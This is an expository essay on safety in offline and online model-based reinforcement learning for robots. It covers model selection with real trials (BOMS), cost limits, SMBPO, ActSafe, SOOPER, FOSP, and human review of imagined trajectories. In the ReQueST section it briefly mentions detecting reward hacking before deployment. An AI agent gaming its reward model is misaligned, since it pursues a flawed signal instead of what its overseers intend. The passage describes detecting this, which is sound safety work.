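Real trials can help an offline learner more when they are used to choose between specific alternatives. A single dataset can produce many world models, because the result of training depends on the random start and on when training stops. Researchers in the field usually tune their methods using real test scores, and Yang, Hung and colleagues (2025) turned this practice into a method with a fixed budget of trials in *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection*.

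They first show how poorly the usual criteria work. For each task, they used MOPO to train 150 candidate models on the same recordings. One criterion picks the model with the lowest prediction error on held-back recordings. Another, *off-policy evaluation*, estimates from the recordings how well each resulting policy would perform. These are the real returns of the chosen policies on datasets of medium quality:

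| Robot | Best candidate | Lowest prediction error | Off-policy evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,073 | 821 | 495 |
| Walker | 4,002 | 39 | 3,618 |
| Cheetah | 6,607 | 5,978 | 4,355 |

For the walker, the model with the lowest prediction error produced an almost useless policy. Both criteria depend on the recordings, so both are limited by gaps in what the recordings cover.

The alternative, BOMS, works as follows:

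1. It picks a candidate model, at random in the first round, and trains a policy in it with MOPO's uncertainty penalty.
2. It runs the policy for a few real episodes and records the average return.
3. It estimates the returns of the remaining candidates from those of similar models. Two models count as similar if they predict nearly the same next states and rewards for the same actions.
4. It picks the next candidate by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, and repeats the cycle.

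The similarity between two models at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With ℓ = 1, a model at distance 0.5 from one already tested has a similarity of 0.88 to it, and a model at distance 2 has 0.14. A good result therefore raises the estimate for the near model a lot but leaves the estimate for the distant one uncertain. BOMS also tries some distant models because it adds a bonus for uncertainty, similar to Sutton's exploration bonus.

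Yang and colleagues score the choice by its *regret*, which is 0 for the best of the 150 candidates and 100 for a policy with a return of zero. Across nine datasets for walking, hopping and running robots, average regret was 46.5 for selection by prediction error and 42.2 for selection by off-policy evaluation. With BOMS, it was 27.7 after 5 rounds and 15.7 after 20.

The selection method didn't always beat off-policy evaluation. On one walker dataset that mixed medium and expert recordings, its regret was still 74.3 after 20 rounds, compared with 19.4 for off-policy evaluation. Selection also can't do better than the best candidate model, and in a door-opening task it raised the success rate from zero to only 16.3%.

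Yang and colleagues emphasise that five rounds use real data equal to only 1% to 2.5% of the recordings. For the walking robots, each round takes five episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so 20 rounds can use 100,000 steps, or 10% of the million recorded steps. Chen and colleagues' offline agents recovered when they retrained on that same share of new data. BOMS uses its trials only to choose a model, so the chosen model keeps its errors. An engineer could use the same episodes for both choosing and retraining, but Yang and colleagues don't compare the two.

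BOMS also has to run poor policies in the real environment to identify them. Yang and colleagues note that BOMS doesn't guarantee these trials are safe, and they suggest combining it with early stopping or a cautious backup policy.

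## Unsafe actions during learning and after release

Every online learner has to run some bad policies in the real environment, as Yang and colleagues' selection method does. An offline learner takes no such risks while it learns, but it is released with any unsafe behavior it has picked up. A fair comparison has to count the harm both during learning and after release.

### Costs and cost limits

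Researchers who study safe reinforcement learning usually keep danger apart from reward. Each step has a *cost* as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost over an episode stays within a limit d:

maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

If a single score combined collisions and arrival time, the charger robot could make up for any number of collisions by arriving earlier. A separate limit on collisions prevents this.

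The limit applies to the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) allows a cost of 25 per episode in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps. If every step inside a hazard costs 1, a policy can avoid hazards for 39 episodes, spend the whole of the fortieth inside one, and still meet the limit. Gao and colleagues warn that standard constrained methods don't guarantee safety on each trajectory, and that a discounted budget penalizes later violations less. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds only 0.007 to the total.

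*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a stricter rule that every state the agent visits must be safe. The paper also explains that *safe exploration* differs from the rest of the field because every policy the agent runs while learning must be safe, not only the final one. The policy must be able to continue safely forever, so stopping a trial just before an accident isn't enough.

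A *constraint violation* is a real, not imagined, step or episode in which the agent breaks a limit the designers chose. The final policy's cost doesn't include violations during training, so studies of online methods need to report both.

### One failure in training or a hundred in service

Suppose an online learner fails once in training and never again. An offline learner has no failures in training, but its released policy fails in 1% of runs. Over 10,000 runs, the offline learner's expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Over 50 runs it is 0.5, which is fewer than the online learner's one failure. The two totals are equal at 100 runs.

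Real online learners fail more than once and don't become perfect. If K is the number of failures in training, N the number of runs after release, and p_off and p_on the two failure rates after release, online learning leads to fewer failures in total when

K < N × (p_off − p_on)

If online learning causes 500 failures in training but lowers the failure rate after release from 1% to 0.2%, it reduces total failures only after 62,500 runs. This point can come much sooner when damage is counted, because in training engineers can pad the floor, slow the motors and keep a hand on the emergency stop. If a failure in a customer's home does 20 times as much damage as one in training, online learning reduces total damage after 3,125 runs.

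The figure of 100 failures also depends on nobody intervening. If the runs happen one after another and the company withdraws the robot at the first accident, the offline policy also causes one failure, on average at the hundredth run. But a fleet of thousands of robots working at the same time can fail many times before anyone reacts.

Adding up failures is not useful when a single failure is irreversible, such as a death. The online learner's one failure in training is already the event the company had to prevent. The offline policy avoids that failure in training, but after release it has a 63% chance of causing one within 100 runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and is almost certain to cause one within 10,000. It is clearly safer only over a very short period of service, such as ten runs, when the chance is about 10%.

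To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs below 5%, the failure rate must be below about 5 in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 584,000 real trials without a failure. Where harm is irreversible, both arrangements therefore need a way to identify dangers the agent has never encountered.

These failure rates are invented. A real comparison would count every failure by an offline and an online learner on the same task, from the first training step to the end of deployment. Nobody seems to have published one.

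### Avoiding a crash by imagining it first

An online learner can reduce real harm by encountering dangers in its model first. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) illustrate this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* with a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is too fast and too close, braking can no longer prevent a collision, even though the car hasn't hit anyone yet. They call such a state *irrecoverable*. An agent that imagines far enough ahead can slow down before it reaches such a state.

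The engineer supplies a rule for recognizing violations, such as "the robot has fallen over", but doesn't have to list the irrecoverable states. The method assumes only that a violation follows within H\* steps of entering an irrecoverable state. In imagination, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step.

C has to be large enough that no reward collected before the crash makes up for it. At best, an unsafe route earns the highest reward r_max for H\* steps and −C from then on. At worst, a safe route earns the lowest reward r_min forever. The safe route has the higher value if

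C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H\* − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 for H\* = 10 and 1.73 for H\* = 100. The penalty has to be larger when the agent can collect rewards for longer before the crash.

This result assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. Thomas and colleagues also consider a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. The model must be *calibrated*, meaning that the set always contains the true next state. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action has a value at least as high as that of the worst safe route, the agent picks a safe action. In unfamiliar places the set may be so wide that no action meets this condition, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

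Their algorithm, SMBPO, adds the penalty to MBPO's cycle of real trials, retraining and short imagined rollouts. A violation ends a real episode early. After each episode, SMBPO recomputes C from the highest and lowest rewards so far and generates imagined rollouts of 10 steps. The critic and the policy then train on 10% real and 90% imagined steps, with unsafe states given the value −C/(1 − γ).

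Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that had to run forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. They compared SMBPO with four safety methods that have no world model. Averaged over five runs, SMBPO reached similar or higher returns with far fewer violations. Plain MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but caused more violations. Thomas and colleagues plot the violations as curves and give no totals. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

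Unlike the algorithm in the proof, the tested one averages over the models in the ensemble instead of taking the worst prediction, because the worst case seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore. The proof also covers only environments without randomness. SMBPO reduces violations during training but doesn't eliminate them. It begins with random actions, so its models presumably learn about falling partly from real falls.

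Two later systems added cost limits to the Dreamer family. LAMBDA (2022) extended the original Dreamer, and SafeDreamer (2023) added cost predictions to DreamerV3's world model. Both give cost a penalty weight that rises while the policy exceeds the limit, so the policy gradually gives up reward for safety. Because the weight rises in response to violations, it can't prevent the first ones. Both systems are among the methods that As and colleagues say don't ensure safety during learning.

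### Methods that aim to be safe from the first episode

ActSafe (As et al.) is designed to keep every policy within the cost limit while the agent learns. It maintains a set of models that fit the data so far and evaluates each policy by the highest cost that any of them predicts. Suppose the limit is 25 and three plausible models predict costs of 12, 18 and 31 for a new policy. The average is about 20, but ActSafe rejects the policy because 31 exceeds the limit.

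The agent needs data that rule out the third model before it can use this policy. So it first runs approved policies that lead through states where its models are most uncertain. As the predictions become more precise, more policies pass the test. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to pursuing reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe.

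In the first experiments, ActSafe used Gaussian processes, statistical models that calculate the margin of error of their predictions. A pendulum had to avoid swinging too fast, and a cart balancing a pole had to stay near the middle of its track. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking these limits. A version that relied on the average prediction broke them, as did an exploration method that ignored safety. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than either of them achieved.

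The tests with camera images in Safety Gym are less strict. A neural network with random initial weights contains no information about hazards, so the agent first collects 200,000 steps (200 full episodes, or 4% of the 5 million training steps) with no penalty for violations. After this warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA, CPO (an older method without a world model) and a version of SafeDreamer. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward.

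The ActSafe paper defends the warm-up as realistic because engineers could collect the first data under supervision. Supervision may limit the damage, but violations in those 200 episodes still count as violations during learning. The proof doesn't cover this version of ActSafe, because it approximates the worst case with a penalty for disagreement among the ensemble's models, and the strength of that penalty is a tuning parameter.

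SOOPER, a newer method that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts from a single cautious policy that already meets the limit. A new policy proposes each action, and SOOPER allows it only if

cost so far + γᵗ × (pessimistic cost of this action, followed by the cautious policy) < d

If an action might push the total cost over the limit, SOOPER blocks it and the cautious policy takes over. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, SOOPER allows an action that would add at most 3 and blocks one that might add 5.

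The new policy can try anything in imagination, but an imagined rollout ends when the cautious policy would take over. The new policy then receives a low estimate of what the cautious one would earn from there, so it learns to avoid a takeover wherever it can earn more on its own. MOReL also ends rollouts at doubtful steps, but SOOPER keeps collecting real data, so a region that is off limits at first can become available later. Wendl and colleagues report better safety and performance than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks, and also tested SOOPER on real hardware.

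Both papers prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proofs share several assumptions:

- The agent starts with at least one policy that meets the limit. As and colleagues consider safety unrealistic without any prior knowledge.
- The model is calibrated throughout learning, so the truth always lies within its margin of error.
- Similar actions in similar states have similar outcomes and costs. The edge of a staircase fits this badly, because a centimetre can separate a stop from a fall.
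- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution, though both papers expect the results to extend to similar kinds of noise.

The first assumption gives offline learning a role in safe online learning, because both papers suggest that the initial policy could come from recorded data or a simulator. That policy then has to be safe where the robot will work.

### FOSP: offline training, then fine-tuning

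*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) measured how safe such an offline policy is and what happens when it continues learning. The system builds on DreamerV3, and its world model also predicts cost. During offline training, FOSP keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior and estimates the chance that the policy will stay within the safety constraints. At a 90% chance, reward has a weight of 0.9 and cost a weight of 0.1. As the chance falls, the policy focuses more on returning to safety.

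For online fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues freeze this policy and add a second one that continues to learn. Both policies propose an action at every step, and the agent picks one at random, with a higher probability of picking the one with the better balance of estimated reward and cost. Cao and colleagues add each new trial to the data for retraining the world model. Unlike SOOPER's cautious policy, the frozen policy doesn't take over at a fixed limit, so the agent isn't guaranteed to choose the safer action.

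The simulated tasks require a small robot or car to reach goals, press buttons or push an object without touching hazards, using only camera images. Cao and colleagues trained offline for a million steps and fine-tuned for 500,000. The table shows average reward and cost per episode over five runs, with the highest cost at any of the four checkpoints in between:

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Highest cost during fine-tuning | Cost after |
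|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 | 21.5 | 1.45 | 3.40 | 0.20 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 9.62 | 8.64 | 2.19 |
| PointPush1 | 4.1 | 13.3 | 18.12 | 1.50 | 0.16 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 | 13.6 | 7.56 | 1.49 | 0.23 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 1.62 | 1.06 | 0.07 |

Fine-tuning raised reward and lowered cost in all five tasks, but in PointGoal1 the cost more than doubled in the first 20,000 steps before it fell. If the cost changed evenly between checkpoints, and the checkpoints reflect what happened in training, the agent's total cost stayed above what the unchanged offline policy would have accumulated until about step 160,000. Over all 500,000 steps, the agent's average cost was about 0.65 per episode, compared with 1.45 for the offline policy.

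Offline training clearly helped FOSP, which had lower reward and higher cost in every task when it learned online from scratch, even after a million steps. SafeDreamer, given the same offline training and fine-tuning, ended with an average cost of 1.01, compared with 0.54 for FOSP, but did better than FOSP in PointGoal1.

These costs exclude violations that occurred while the training data was being collected. A third of the 600 recorded trajectories in each task came from a DreamerV3 agent that Cao and colleagues had trained for 1.5 million steps without regard to safety. Many of the violations from which FOSP learned about hazards were therefore not counted.

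The robot tests were harder. A robot arm had to reach a target without touching obstacles, after offline training on 200 recordings that a person had made by remote control. Cao and colleagues then changed the shape of the obstacles or the target, or added obstacles, to create three unfamiliar tasks. Each figure comes from 20 tests:

| Task | Success before | Success during | Success after | Violations before | Violations during | Violations after |
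|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 65% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 60% | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Across the three tasks, the arm touched an obstacle in 32 of 60 tests before fine-tuning and in 14 of 60 afterwards. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but a robot that hits something in almost a quarter of its runs isn't ready for release. These results contradict the paper's description of FOSP as fine-tuning without constraint violations.

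Learning during deployment seems to have caused no extra violations in these tests. The arm fine-tuned its policy for 40 rounds per task. If each round was one trial, a violation rate of 42% means about 17 contacts, while the unchanged offline policy would have had about 21 in the same number of trials. But the offline policy was too unsafe to run unsupervised, and it falls far short of the safe starting policy that SOOPER requires, even though the changes to the scene were modest.

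### Where the knowledge of danger comes from

Cao and colleagues also varied the recorded training data in PointGoal2. When the data came only from a safe policy, the world model learned to predict no violations. The agent then ignored the hazards and earned high rewards with frequent violations. When the data came only from an unsafe policy, the agent became too cautious to do its task. Adding random behavior to either kind of data reduced the problem.

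The better a company's operators were at avoiding accidents, the less a model can learn about accidents from its driving archive. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in World-VLA-Loop, where a world model trained without near-misses tended to predict success. In Cao and colleagues' robot dataset, the arm touched an obstacle in 50 of the 200 recordings. Offline learning avoids violations by the learner, but these contacts still had to happen while the data was being recorded.

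This requirement also applies to video models. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains vision-language-action policies for safety entirely inside a video world model, so the policy's exploration can't damage anything. But the policy can't learn to avoid a spill or a crushed object if the model has no basis for predicting one.

Engineers can supply some of the missing knowledge. Thomas and colleagues define falling over as a violation, so their agent doesn't have to discover that falling is bad, but it still has to learn which movements lead to a fall. When a danger is hard to define in a rule, people can judge examples instead.

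### Human review of imagined behavior

Reddy and colleagues developed a way of collecting such judgements, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). It works roughly as follows:

1. A model of the environment generates hypothetical trajectories.
2. A person rates the behavior in them.
3. A reward model learns to predict the person's ratings.
4. An agent learns its task from the reward model.

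A person can thus mark driving off the road as bad without a car actually doing it. ReQueST also looks for trajectories whose ratings would reveal the most about what the person wants. The most informative trajectories may be unrealistic, so the method has to balance how informative they are against how realistic they are, and the best balance differed between tasks.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in simulated experiments on handwritten digits, two-dimensional navigation and an image-based car-racing game. They report that it learned accurate reward models that carried over to new environments, and that it needed fewer ratings than earlier methods adapted for comparison. They also report that it detected reward hacking before the agent went into use. When a person gives a low rating to an imagined trajectory that the reward model scores highly, the disagreement reveals the model's mistake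 while it is still harmless.

Rahtz and colleagues applied the approach to three-dimensional environments in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). People again judged hypothetical trajectories so the agent didn't have to enter unsafe states. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses people's reasons as well as their preferences.

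Human review can correct a wrong idea of what is bad, but it is much less suited to correcting a wrong prediction of what will happen. Suppose the charger robot's model has only seen flat floors and shows the robot gliding over the top of a staircase as if the floor continued. If the image looks plausible, the reviewer will approve it, though an attentive reviewer may notice the mistake, as Amigo and colleagues did with their imagined humanoid. If the reviewer misses it, the physical facts have to come from data on real falls, a simulator or an engineer's rule.

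Reviewing also takes time. If one imagined trajectory in 1,000 contains a dangerous act, a person watching random ten-second clips needs about eight hours for a 95% chance of seeing one. ReQueST's targeted search could shorten this considerably if it targets the right trajectories. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people can judge the behavior they see, which becomes harder as tasks grow more complex.

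### A fixed policy or one that keeps learning

The main safety argument for offline learning is that it produces a fixed policy. A company can test this policy, have outsiders examine it, and release it unchanged. If the company runs 3,000 real trials without a failure, the result applies to every copy it ships, as long as the conditions of use resemble those of the tests.

A policy that keeps learning after approval soon differs from the version that passed. Repeating the 3,000 trials for every weekly update would take 100 of the week's 168 hours. Skipping them is risky because updates can make a policy worse. For example, Kieto's game policy collapsed repeatedly, and FOSP's cost in PointGoal1 rose before it fell. Neither case involved a released product, so how often updates would cause accidents in service is still unsettled.

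Inspection also has limits. Nobody can read a neural network's future behavior from its weights, so inspecting a policy mostly means testing it, in reality or in a model, and the inspectors have to think of the right conditions to test. Cao and colleagues measured how much a few new obstacles and targets can matter, and an inspector who tested their arm only in its original scene could easily have missed the problem. A fixed policy can also become unsafe when its surroundings change, for instance when the owner of the charger robot has the floor polished.

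The corresponding argument for online learning is that errors appear early, on a few machines and with engineers present. The evidence partly supports this. Fine-tuning more than halved the arm's violations, and ActSafe's simple experiments show that an agent can explore without any violations when its model is good enough. But training reveals only errors that occur under training conditions.

A company can combine the two by repairing the policy between releases, keeping each released policy fixed and testing the next one before release. Every version can then be inspected, but known errors remain in the released policy until the next version is ready. At 10,000 runs a month and a failure rate of 1%, each month of delay leads to another 100 failures unless the company restricts or withdraws the robot.

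SOOPER suggests another approach, in which inspectors could approve the cautious policy and the rule for when it takes over, and leave the learning policy free to change. The cautious policy could then be tested thoroughly once instead of every week. But the takeover rule depends on the learned model's cost estimates, which change with every retraining. If an update makes those estimates too low, the cautious policy takes over too late. Inspectors would therefore also have to check the estimates after each update, and how many real trials that would take is an open question.
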